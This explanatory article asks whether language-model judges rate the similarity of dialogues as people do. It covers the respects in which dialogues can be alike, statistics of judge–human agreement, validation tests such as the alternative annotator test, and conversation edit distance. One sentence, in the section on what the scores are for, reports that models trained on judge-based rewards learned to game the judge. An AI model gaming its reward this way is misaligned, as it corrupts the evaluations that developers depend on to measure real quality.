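# Do Language-Model Judges Score the Similarity of Dialogues as People Do?

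## What dialogue similarity means and how a language model scores it

Dialogue similarity is how alike two conversations are. A dialogue is a sequence of turns by two or more speakers, and a turn is whatever one speaker says or types before another takes over. Support chats, tutoring sessions and arguments on web forums all count. Researchers who build or study conversational software often want a number for how alike two dialogues are, called a similarity score, and many now get it from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. A model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater is called an LLM judge.

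The mechanics are simple. A program pastes the two transcripts into a written instruction (the prompt), sends the whole text to the model, and reads a number out of the reply. Here is an invented prompt of the plainest sort:

> Read the two conversations below. On a scale from 0 to 10, how similar are they? 0 means that they have nothing in common, and 10 means that they are practically the same conversation. Give the number first, then one sentence with your reason.
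>
> Conversation A: [first transcript]
>
> Conversation B: [second transcript]

The prompt sets the scale, which varies between papers. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) uses a model's score from 1 to 100 as a baseline for its own more elaborate measure, while *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5. Rescaling would not make the scores comparable, because the prompts also differ in what counts as alike. Jung and colleagues told the model to compare changes of tone, patterns of interaction, conversational strategies and the order of all these, and to ignore topics and facts. Veyret and colleagues wanted to know whether a simulated conversation kept the issue, requests and outcome of a real one, along with its progress toward a solution, and they told the model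 not to reward shared wording. Two chats about unrelated products, with the same rise and fall of temper, could score near the top under Jung and colleagues' prompt and near the bottom under Veyret and colleagues', and the invented prompt above does not specify which kind of similarity to score.

### The respects in which two dialogues can be alike

The philosopher Nelson Goodman complained in 1972 that "similar" means very little until someone adds in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, give the example of Mary saying that John is similar to Bill. Her listener may have no idea what she means until she mentions that both are avid chess players. Bär, Zesch and Gurevych (2015), in *Composing Measures for Computing Text Similarity*, sort the ways texts can be similar into content, structure and style. In their example, one reader finds two Tolstoy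 novels completely unlike because the plots, people and places differ, while a scholar of disputed authorship finds them very much alike in style.

Comparing dialogues calls for somewhat finer distinctions. Two dialogues can share a topic, such as damaged deliveries, without sharing specific content, such as a particular kettle or refund. They can also match in flow, which is the order of the turns and the moves made in them; in style, such as politeness or message length; and in outcome, which covers whether the problem was solved and the mood in which the speakers parted. Dialogues that match in one of these respects tend to match in others, as Bär and colleagues point out for texts, but they don't always.

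The two invented customer-service chats described here have the same topic, facts and wording, but they differ in turn order and, arguably, in outcome. In the first, a customer writes that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid, that this is the second time, and that she is fed up. The agent replies that he is sorry about the lid and has sent a refund, and the chat ends. In the second, the agent has already seen the courier's damage report and writes first, with the same apology and refund. The customer replies with the same complaint, and the chat ends.

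Two people can read this pair of chats correctly and still score it differently. A clerk who sorts chats by the fault reported could sensibly give it 9 out of 10, while a manager who trains agents might give it 3 because one chat ends with a repair and the other with a complaint. Jung and colleagues similarly observe that a conversation whose tone shifts from passive-aggressive to conciliatory is very different from one whose tone shifts the other way.

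Turn order needs keeping apart from presentation order, which is the order in which a judge or rater sees the two dialogues. Moving the apology ahead of the complaint changes a dialogue. Swapping which transcript carries the label A changes neither of them. So if s(A, B) is the score with A shown first, a sound judge of plain similarity should give s(A, B) = s(B, A), while remaining free to score a dialogue and its reordered copy below a perfect match. (The equality need not hold under a prompt like that of Veyret and colleagues, where one transcript is the reference and the other is an imitation of it.)

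People may judge similarity in different respects when nobody names one. Bär and colleagues asked three raters how similar the texts were in each of 50 pairs of short texts, without specifying a respect, then correlated each rater's answers with an existing set of human ratings. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.85 for two raters and 0.65 for the third, where 1 means an identical ranking. When asked for reasons, the first two said they had looked only at content. The third had also given credit for similar organisation, for instance when both texts introduced a topic, quoted somebody and closed with a reaction. Three raters are too few to estimate how common this is, and the texts were not dialogues, but the case shows that raters can interpret the same open question as two different tasks.

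A larger study of single replies found a similar pattern. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of chatbot replies for overall similarity, and later rate the same pairs separately for meaning and for form. Overall ratings correlated strongly with meaning when form was held constant (a partial correlation of 0.714), and also with form, though more weakly, when meaning was held constant (0.326). Form may have affected the ratings more in this sample than it would with ordinary replies, because the researchers had edited some pairs to vary the form while keeping the content.

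Medin and colleagues take Goodman's criticism seriously but think similarity can still be measured. They argue that the act of comparing two things systematically narrows the respects in which they are compared, and they note that people's similarity ratings agree fairly well with one another. But the ratings shift with context. In an experiment they cite, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike once the context of pets had come up. A fair test of an LLM judge therefore has to ask people and the model the same question. If the model is told to ignore topic and the human raters get no instructions, a disagreement between them may reflect only the difference in instructions.

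### What the scores are for

Much of the recent demand for dialogue similarity scores comes from work on user simulators, models that play the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers test assistants against simulated people because real ones are slow and expensive, but these tests are of little use if the simulated people do not behave like real ones. Veyret and colleagues trained small models on tens of thousands of technical-support chats from a telecommunications company, had the models generate new chats from role descriptions of the original speakers, and used a judge to score how faithfully each new chat reproduced its original. *MirrorBench* (2026), a test suite for simulated users, includes a similar metric, in which a judge compares the simulated user's transcript with a human reference and returns a similarity between 0 and 1.

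The score can also be used to train a model. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write descriptions of users that a simulator could use to re-enact their conversations. They compared four training methods. In one, the model writes several descriptions of the same user, a simulator holds a conversation from each, and a judge scores each conversation against the original. Training then pushes the model toward the descriptions that scored higher than the others for that user. They also used a judge to evaluate the finished descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10.

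A flaw in the score matters more when the score is used to train a model than in a one-off comparison, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which used judge scores for single replies as rewards, gives examples of models that learned to game the judge.

Similarity scores also let analysts group transcripts, which helps contact centres that hold more of them than anyone can read. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of dialogues. To cluster just 200 online debates, Jung and colleagues needed scores for 19,900 pairs. No panel of volunteers would rate that many pairs carefully, which is the main reason to automate the scoring. Their measure, which has a language model compare dialogues in several steps, split the debates into two main groups. In one group, 34% of the conversations had ended with the original poster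 declaring a change of mind, compared with 1% in the other.

### Measures before language-model judges

Older automatic measures mostly compared words or averaged meanings. A word-overlap measure turns each dialogue into a list of word counts, usually giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The later approach converts each sentence or turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and averages a dialogue's embeddings e₁, …, eₙ into one, (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Neither word counts nor averages depend on order, so both measures give the two kettle chats a perfect 1.

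The loss also appears on real data. *We've had this conversation before* (Lavi, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2021) compares averaged embeddings with a distance computed from the labelled sequence of moves in each dialogue (request, offer, confirm and so on). The correlation was 0.265 for scripted service dialogues and 0.031, almost zero, for a Microsoft support forum. The paper proposes an edit distance between conversations instead.

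In an earlier paper, *Combining Textual Content and Structure to Improve Dialog Similarity*, Appel, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2018) compared dialogues by structure as well as text. They ranked dialogues by weighted word overlap, ranked them again by four structural features, and added the two rankings together. The features were the number of turns, the average number of words per turn, the number of "cycles" (stretches in which a speaker keeps rephrasing until the other understands or the speaker gives up) and the average length of a cycle. On 1,154 telephone conversations, the content and structure rankings were very different, which shows that dialogues with similar content need not have similar structure.

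Appel and colleagues also concluded that the combination was more accurate than either part, but their evidence is thin. They had no dialogues with known similarity to test against, so they showed instead that the combined ranking was closer to each of the two original rankings than those were to each other. Adding two rankings almost always produces this result. They left the comparison with human judgement to future work. Their measure of "structure" also depends more on counts than on sequence. The kettle chats have the same number of turns, the same average length and no cycles, so this measure, too, treats them as identical.

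Other proposals deliberately keep or ignore the order. *TaskDiff* (2023) compares two service dialogues by their distributions of intents (what a speaker is trying to get done), slots (details such as a date or a city) and utterances. It requires a predefined list of intents and slots. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) suggests treating a dialogue as a sentence whose "words" are actions, so that order-sensitive measures from translation and summarisation apply. It also offers a turn-level alternative, which compares what users tend to do after each kind of system action, and notes that this loses the order.

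An LLM judge receives the whole transcript in order, so it has the information that averaging discards. Experiments are needed to show whether turn order affects its score, and whether the effect is as large as it is for a person.

### Similarity, quality and the size of the thing compared

Most research on LLM judges concerns quality, and a good record at judging quality does not carry over to judging similarity. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), judges either gave one conversation a success score from 0 to 10 or picked the more successful of two. The second task resembles a similarity task because the prompt contains two transcripts, but the judge decides which is better, not how alike they are. Two bad conversations can be nearly identical, and a simulator that faithfully reproduces a rambling, contradictory customer should score high on similarity and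 low on coherence.

Veyret and colleagues ran both kinds of prompt on the same material and got different results. Their judge scored coherence over whole conversations higher for customers played by the model gpt-4o-mini than for real customers (4.98 against 4.52 out of 5). On fidelity to the original conversations, gpt-4o-mini got 3.62, behind a much smaller model trained on the company's chats, which got 3.81. Human-likeness is a third property, which *MirrorBench* measures separately by having the judge pick the conversation whose user sounds more like a person. A simulated user could pass that test every time while behaving nothing like the particular person it was meant to copy.

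Many studies that report a similarity score compare single replies. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a typical example, the judge extracts the key points of the real user's reply and scores how well a generated reply covers them. Both replies follow the same conversation history, so differences cannot build up over several turns, and the order of turns does not affect the score.

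Which simulator is rated most faithful can depend on whether the judge scores single turns or whole conversations. Veyret and colleagues used the same judge model and the same 0-to-5 scale for both. On single turns, gpt-4o-mini scored highest of their simulators at 3.02, just ahead of a small model at 2.98 that beat it on whole conversations. The single-turn margin is slight, and the two prompts were not worded identically.

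### The question to put to a score

A similarity score can replace human judgement only if it rises and falls with that judgement, does so for the same reasons, and does so on the kind of dialogues it will be used for.

The second and third conditions are easy to skip. Suppose a judge's score depends only on topic. Its scores will agree rather well with people's on random pairs from a mixed archive, where some chats are about parcels and others about passwords, because topic is most of what varies. But each simulated customer chat starts from a description of its original, so the topic nearly always matches, and good imitations differ from poor ones in flow, style, detail and outcome. The same judge would give almost all of these pairs the same high score.

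The first condition is difficult to assess because people's judgements differ. Lavi and colleagues call rating the precise similarity of two dialogues an extremely challenging task because perceptions of it are subjective, as the clerk and the manager with their two kettle chats illustrate. A judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with one another, so any figure for its agreement with people should be reported with a figure for agreement among people.

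## The statistics of agreement between a judge and human raters

Researchers can measure agreement between a judge and people in many ways, and the results can differ widely. Suppose people rate how similar a chat about a broken kettle is to each of four other chats, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An LLM judge rates the same pairs 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the pairs in the same order as people do but rates each one a point higher, so it looks perfect if researchers compare rankings and useless if they count exact matches.

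### Agreement about order

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If xᵢ is the human rating of pair i, yᵢ is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Subtracting the averages removes the judge's extra point, so r is 1 in the example.

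Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. It measures whether the two sets of scores rise together, even if they don't follow a straight line. If a judge with a 100-point scale gave the four pairs 1, 2, 3 and 100, Spearman's ρ would still be 1, while Pearson's r would drop to 0.79.

Kendall's τ (tau) also uses only the order. It takes the rated items two at a time and counts how often people and the judge put the same one higher:

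τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2],

where C is the number of comparisons on which they agree, D the number on which they disagree, and n the number of items. Four items make six comparisons. The judge agrees with people on all of them, so τ is 1.

When raters make choices instead of giving scores, agreement can be measured by triplet accuracy, the share of triplets in which the judge makes the same choice as people. With the kettle chat as the anchor, any two of the other four chats complete a triplet, and the judge agrees with people in all six. When all the triplets share one anchor and there are no ties, the accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2. Random guessing gets half of such triplets right, but only a third if the task is to find the odd one out, so an accuracy of 0.6 is mediocre in the first format and respectable in the second. Accuracy against the majority choice also treats a 51–49 split among raters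 as if it were unanimous. Some studies therefore compare the whole distribution of choices, for example by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

### Agreement about the numbers

The simplest check of the numbers is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same score. In the example it is 0. Raw agreement takes no account of luck, which Cohen's kappa (κ) does:

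κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned scores at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People and the judge each use the scores 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so Pₑ is 3 × (1/4 × 1/4), or about 0.19. Pₒ is 0, so kappa is (0 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), or about −0.23, which is lower than a random judge's expected kappa even though this judge ranks perfectly.

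That is harsh for a scale on which 4 is nearly 5. Plain kappa treats a miss by one point and a miss by four points alike, because it was built for categories without an order. Quadratically weighted kappa counts each miss by its square:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

In the example, the observed average is 1 and the chance average is 3.5, which gives about 0.71. The formula can also be written 2·Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²], where Var is the variance of each set of scores and Cov is their covariance. The last term in the denominator is the square of the constant offset between the two sets, which doesn't affect correlation.

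Both kappas compare two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha (α) handles any number of raters, including raters who skipped some items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the pooled data. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. Nominal alpha counts any difference as a full disagreement, which gives −0.12 in the example. Interval alpha uses the squared gap between the scores, which gives 0.71. Ordinal alpha uses the number of ratings that lie between the two scores. Because the choice can change the result this much, readers need to know which version a paper used to interpret its "Krippendorff's alpha".

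The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in the scores by source. It is the share that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = σ²(items) / [σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error)].

The rater term covers habits such as one rater always scoring a point higher than another. The version above measures absolute agreement, while versions that leave this term out measure consistency. The example has a consistency of 1 and an absolute agreement of 0.77.

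A second invented judge uses the scale exactly as people do but swaps the scores of the two most similar pairs, giving 1, 2, 4 and 3.

| Coefficient | Judge one point too high (2, 3, 4, 5) | Judge with one swap (1, 2, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Triplet accuracy | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Raw agreement | 0% | 50% |
| Cohen's κ | −0.23 | 0.33 |
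| Quadratically weighted κ | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Interval α | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The first judge is better on the top four rows and worse on all the others, so the choice between the judges depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with attractiveness ratings. A researcher who wants the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces needs only consistency, but one who wants every face above a fixed score needs absolute agreement. The same distinction applies to dialogues. Mehri and colleagues' training method compares simulated conversations of the same user with one another, so a constant offset does no harm. But a developer who accepts every simulated chat that scores at least 4 out of 5 would accept too many if the first judge did the scoring.

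Researchers tend to choose an agreement statistic by the type of scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, found that researchers usually use kappa or the ICC for categories and ordered ratings, and Pearson's or Spearman's correlation for continuous scores. If they do the same for a judge that scores from 0 to 100, they may never test whether a 70 from the judge means the same as a 70 from a person.

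### The human ceiling

No judge can correlate perfectly with noisy ratings, and the highest possible correlation can be derived as follows. We can write the human rating of an item as X = T + e, where T is the average rating that infinitely many similar raters would give and e is noise. We can write the judge's score the same way, as Y = U + f. The reliability of the human ratings is the share of their variance that is not noise, R_X = Var(T)/Var(X), and the judge's reliability is R_Y = Var(U)/Var(Y).

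If the noise in each is unrelated to everything else, it has no effect on the covariance, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). But it does inflate both variances, and these stand in the denominator of the correlation. Therefore

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) · √(R_X · R_Y).

This is the attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Since corr(T, U) cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation can be at most √(R_X · R_Y), which is the human ceiling.

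Averaging over more raters raises it, because their noise partly cancels. If one rater has reliability R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = k·R₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·R₁].

If a single rater's reliability is 0.37, which is plausible for a vague question about similarity, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 1.11/1.74, or about 0.64. With a judge whose reliability is 0.9, the ceiling on the correlation between the judge's scores and that average is √(0.64 × 0.9), or about 0.76. The ceiling would be 0.58 with one rater and 0.85 with seven. Going from seven raters to twenty would raise it only to 0.91.

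Real ratings can be noisier still. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbots' medical answers. The ICC for answer quality was 0.524 for one rater and 0.768 for the average of three, while for relevance it was 0.154 and 0.353. A judge with a reliability of 0.9 could reach a correlation of at most about 0.56 with those averaged relevance ratings.

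The formula also shows why agreement between two humans, the usual benchmark, is easier to match than it looks. Two raters with a reliability of 0.37 correlate with each other at 0.37. A judge that tracked their shared opinion perfectly would correlate with either of them at 0.58, because its scores are less noisy. A judge whose true correlation with that shared opinion was only 0.64 would match the human–human figure. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, had judges label chatbot messages in five-turn dialogues for human-like behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings. They report that judge–human agreement was about as high as human–human agreement, and sometimes higher. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the judges label messages as well as a careful panel would.

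In practice the ceiling is an estimate, often a rough one. The meta-analysis *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?* found a correlation of 0.70 between attractiveness ratings based on still photos and those based on moving images. Dividing this by a reliability of 0.73 gives a corrected correlation of 0.96, while a reliability of 0.84 from another study gives 0.83. Small samples make the corrected correlation less accurate. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can be higher than 1.

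Scoring every pair twice and correlating the two runs is the obvious way to estimate the judge's reliability, but it can mislead. A judge with its randomness switched off will repeat its scores almost perfectly, which only means that its biases are stable. If the raters share those biases, such as a tendency to call any two long chats similar, the judge's errors are no longer independent of theirs, and the observed correlation can even exceed the ceiling.

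### Easy pairs, lopsided ratings and shared dialogues

A judge that looks only at topic will correlate well with human raters on an archive that mixes pairs of chats on the same topic with pairs on unrelated topics. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and people and the judge both score the unrelated pairs four points lower on average. Within each group, the judge's scores are uncorrelated with people's, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the groups adds 4 (half the gap, squared) to the covariance and to each variance. The correlation over all the pairs is then (0 + 4)/(1 + 4), or 0.80, although it is 0 within each group.

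Each figure is correct for its own kind of sample. Easy pairs also raise agreement among people, so a ceiling calculated on a mixed sample does not apply to a narrow one.

Lopsided ratings lower kappa and alpha for the same rate of agreement. Suppose that a person and a judge sort 100 pairs into "similar" and "different". Both say "different" for 92 pairs, the person alone says "similar" for four, and the judge alone says "similar" for another four. They agree on 92% of the pairs, but since each says "different" 96% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 92.3% by chance, so kappa is about −0.04. If each had called half of the pairs similar, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

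The two raters in the example do not agree on a single similar pair, so the data give no evidence that the judge can recognise one. The low kappa is therefore not quite the flaw in the statistic that people often take it for when they first see such a result. But it doesn't show whether the judge is bad or the sample held too few similar pairs to find out. Collecting more pairs from the rare end of the scale would settle this, and reporting the raw agreement beside kappa at least makes the problem visible.

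*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured Textual Data* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Amazon in which people and several models rated summaries of employee survey comments. Each summary contained themes with a name, a description and a quotation, and the raters marked how well these matched, from 1 (not aligned) to 3 (completely aligned). They were judging whether short texts fit together, not comparing dialogues. Between the human ratings and those of Claude 2.1, raw agreement was 79%, kappa 0.41, Spearman's correlation 0.62, ordinal alpha 0.60 and nominal alpha 0.42.

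All five figures describe the same ratings. Raw agreement of 79% and a kappa of 0.41 imply chance agreement of about 64%, which is possible only if each rater put roughly two thirds or more of the marks in one category. Kappa is much lower than raw agreement because it corrects for this chance agreement. The correlation and ordinal alpha are higher than kappa because they count near misses as partial agreement.

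By common rules of thumb, a kappa of 0.41 is "moderate", a correlation of 0.62 is "strong", and an alpha of 0.60 is too low to rely on. A reader who sees only one of these descriptions will get the wrong idea. The table is also a poor basis for ranking the models, because its figures for another model, Titan Express, seem inconsistent. It lists a kappa of 0.35 and a nominal alpha of 0.41, but with two raters alpha can exceed kappa only by a tiny correction for sample size.

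Similarity scores for pairs that share a dialogue are not independent, a problem that studies of single texts mostly avoid. Twenty dialogues make 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, but each dialogue appears in 19 of them, so if the judge misreads one dialogue, the error affects 19 scores. A standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 runs from 0.39 to 0.60 with 190 independent observations, and from 0.07 to 0.77 with 20. The correct interval is usually between these two in width, and the first is much too narrow.

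The remedy is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, but it must resample dialogues rather than pairs. For a set of 20 dialogues, a program draws 20 at random with repeats allowed, forms all the pairs among them, leaves out any pair of a dialogue with its own copy, and computes the coefficient. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the coefficients give the interval. Triplets that share dialogues also require resampling by dialogue.

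### Two cut-offs in Judge's Verdict

A coefficient does not establish whether a judge is good enough, so *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) proposed a two-step rule and tested it on 54 models. Three trained annotators had marked 1,994 answers from question-answering systems as wrong, partly right or fully right by comparing each answer with a reference. The models did the same. Each model scored every answer twice, with the answer and reference swapped the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores to cancel any effect of order. The task is close to scoring the similarity of single replies, though only factual agreement counted.

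In the first step, a judge must reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three humans. In the second, the researchers average its kappa with each of the three and compare this with the human–human kappas:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human,

where μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between humans. They call a judge "human-like" if z lies between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is higher. Both count as passing. Thirty-six models cleared the first step and 27 the second, four of them as super-consistent.

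The second step catches errors that correlation misses. The judge in the opening example that scores one point too high would pass the first step with a perfect score and fail the second. But three humans form only three pairs, so σ_human is the spread of three numbers. Very small differences then decide the outcome, and a judge can pass with a lower kappa than one that fails. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754.

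The reported figures also don't fit the formula. Han and colleagues give the human baseline as 0.801, yet Llama-3.3-70B has a positive z even though its kappa of 0.786 is below that baseline. They explain that the human average varies with the model added to the group, but their formula for that average contains only the kappas between humans, which adding a model cannot change.

The fixed cut-off of 0.80 transfers poorly to other data. On this material, where the annotators agreed well (an alpha of 0.79), the best model passed it with 0.88. With the three raters of the earlier example, even a flawless judge would fail, because the ceiling was 0.76. As the topic example showed, a judge with no skill on same-topic pairs can still reach 0.80 if the sample contains enough easy pairs.

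Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or merely miss nuances on which people reasonably differ. The attenuation formula suggests that low noise alone explains at least part of the effect. A judge with little noise of its own tends to agree with each human more than the humans agree with one another, even if it has no special insight.

### The alternative annotator test

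*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with each human annotator instead of using a fixed cut-off. The test needs at least three annotators. It leaves out one at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or the omitted annotator is closer to the rest. For numerical ratings, it measures closeness by the root mean squared difference from the remaining annotators' ratings.

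Suppose three people rate a pair of dialogues 1, 2 and 3, and the judge rates it 2. If we leave out the first person, the judge's differences from the other two are 0 and 1, so its error is √[(0² + 1²)/2], or 0.71. The first person's differences from the same two are 1 and 2, so their error is √[(1² + 2²)/2], or 1.58, and the judge wins this item.

Over all the items, let a be the share on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and b the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both. The judge beats this person if a statistical test (a paired t-test) shows that

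a > b − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The procedure repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the judge beats at least half of them, it passes. Calderon and colleagues advise an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, and they find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

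This design has the advantage of accounting for disagreement among the human raters. When people disagree a lot, the left-out person does badly too, so the judge doesn't have to reach a figure that no human could. Across ten datasets and six models from 2024 or earlier, the results varied widely with the task. The dataset closest to dialogue comparison was MT-Bench, in which experts judge the quality of two chatbot conversations and choose the better one. Every model failed the test on MT-Bench when given the whole dataset and a plain prompt. GPT-4o failed even though it matched the majority choice 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

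The weakest part of the test is ε. In Calderon and colleagues' own analysis, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Whether a judge passes therefore depends largely on a number the researcher picks. The rule also gives judges more leeway against experts than against crowd workers because experts cost more, which is reasonable for budgeting but makes less sense if a pass is meant to show that the judge understands the task.

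Weak annotators also make the test easier for a judge to pass, since they are easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit this, and they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and to use a smaller ε when agreement is low.

A judge can also pass undeservedly when most ratings are the same. In one set of ratings of summaries, 89% of the majority scores were 5. A judge that answered 5 every time, without reading the summaries, would tie with the left-out person on most items. So b could exceed a by only about 0.11, well within an ε of 0.2, and the judge would pass. Calderon and colleagues point this out and suggest giving more weight to items whose majority score is rare. Similarity ratings are very prone to this problem because most random pairs from a large archive have little in common. A judge that always answered 0 could pass on such a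 sample.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by a team that includes all three of the original researchers, addresses several of these faults. It draws a random sample of items, takes three human ratings for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha (α_human). It then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and computes alpha again. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than 0.1 × (1 − α_human) in at least about 95% of many such draws. If the human alpha is 0.8, the drop must be less than 0.02, and if it is 0.3, less than 0.07.

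This version no longer needs the same people to each rate many items, so it suits crowdsourced ratings. Because alpha corrects for chance, a judge that always gives the most common score would also lower alpha wherever people agree on any other score. In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that were less noisy than the humans and under 5% of those that were noisier. On 20 real datasets, none about dialogue similarity, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with the default prompt. Performance depended more on the dataset than on the model.

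Low human agreement is still a weak spot. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against running the test below 0.2. Nor can any test of this kind detect a mistake that the judge and the raters have in common. (It also does nothing to correct the judge's average score, for which there are separate methods that use a sample of human ratings.)

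A judge can also pass overall while disagreeing with one group of raters. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views and found that a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. They saw the same pattern in real ratings of conversation safety: four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. For similarity, the split may be between people like the clerk who sorts chats by fault and people like the manager who cares how they end. If a study recruits mostly clerks, a judge that ignores turn order could pass overall but fail against every manager.

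Finally, both tests treat items as independent, but pairs that share a dialogue are not. Fifteen dialogues make 105 pairs, enough to satisfy either paper's advice on sample size, but these provide less evidence than 105 independent pairs would. The newer test already resamples items, so it could easily be adapted to resample dialogues and rebuild the pairs each time. The t-test in the older one has no such simple fix, so a study that uses it would do better to put each dialogue in only one pair.

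## Human comparisons of which dialogue is more similar

Testing a judge requires human judgements to compare it with, and few exist for the similarity of whole dialogues. Lavi and colleagues ran the main study that collected them in 2021, before LLM judges came into use for this purpose. They showed people an anchor dialogue and two candidates and asked which candidate was more like the anchor. They were testing their own formula, conversation edit distance, but the same design would work for testing a language model.

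### Conversation edit distance

The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion. Lavi and colleagues applied the idea to dialogues, with turns in place of letters. Inserting or deleting a turn adds 1 to the distance, and replacing a turn with one that means nearly the same thing adds little.

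Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i turns of dialogue A into the first j turns of dialogue B. If one side is empty, the cost is just the number of turns on the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three smaller ones:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + w(aᵢ, bⱼ) }.

The three options are to delete turn aᵢ, insert turn bⱼ, or replace aᵢ with bⱼ. A program computes the values in order, starting with the shortest openings, and the value for the two complete dialogues is the distance between them.

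The replacement cost depends on the embeddings of the two turns and on who is speaking:

w(aᵢ, bⱼ) = α · [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)] if the speaker is the same, and infinity if not.

The infinite cost prevents any match between turns by different speakers. Without it, the formula could pair a customer's statement that a lid is cracked with an agent's question about whether the lid is cracked, since the wording is almost the same even though the turns do different things. *In Dialogues We Learn* (2024), a paper on personalised chatbots that reuses the measure, keeps this rule.

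The scaling factor α sets how similar two turns must be for the formula to pair them. Deleting one turn and inserting another adds 2 to the distance, so the formula replaces one turn with another only if that adds less than 2. Lavi and colleagues fitted α separately for each of their two datasets and got 2.2 and 2.7. At 2.2, the formula can pair turns up to a cosine distance of about 0.91, which rules out very little. At 2.7, the limit is about 0.74.

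Take two invented chats of three turns each. In one, a customer reports a cracked kettle, the agent sends a refund, and the customer says thanks. In the other, a customer reports a broken toaster, the agent offers a replacement, and the customer says thanks. Suppose the cosine distances are 0.3 between the two reports, 0.4 between the agents' turns, 0.1 between the two thank-yous, and 0.9 between a report and a thank-you. With α at 2.2, the program fills in this table:

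| | Start | Reports toaster | Offers replacement | Says thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reports kettle | 1 | 0.66 | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| Sends refund | 2 | 1.66 | 1.54 | 2.54 |
| Says thanks | 3 | 2.66 | 2.54 | 1.76 |

The 1.54 in the middle is the lowest of three possible totals. Deleting the refund or inserting the replacement offer would each give 2.66, while swapping one for the other adds 2.2 × 0.4, or 0.88, to the previous 0.66. The final distance is 1.76.

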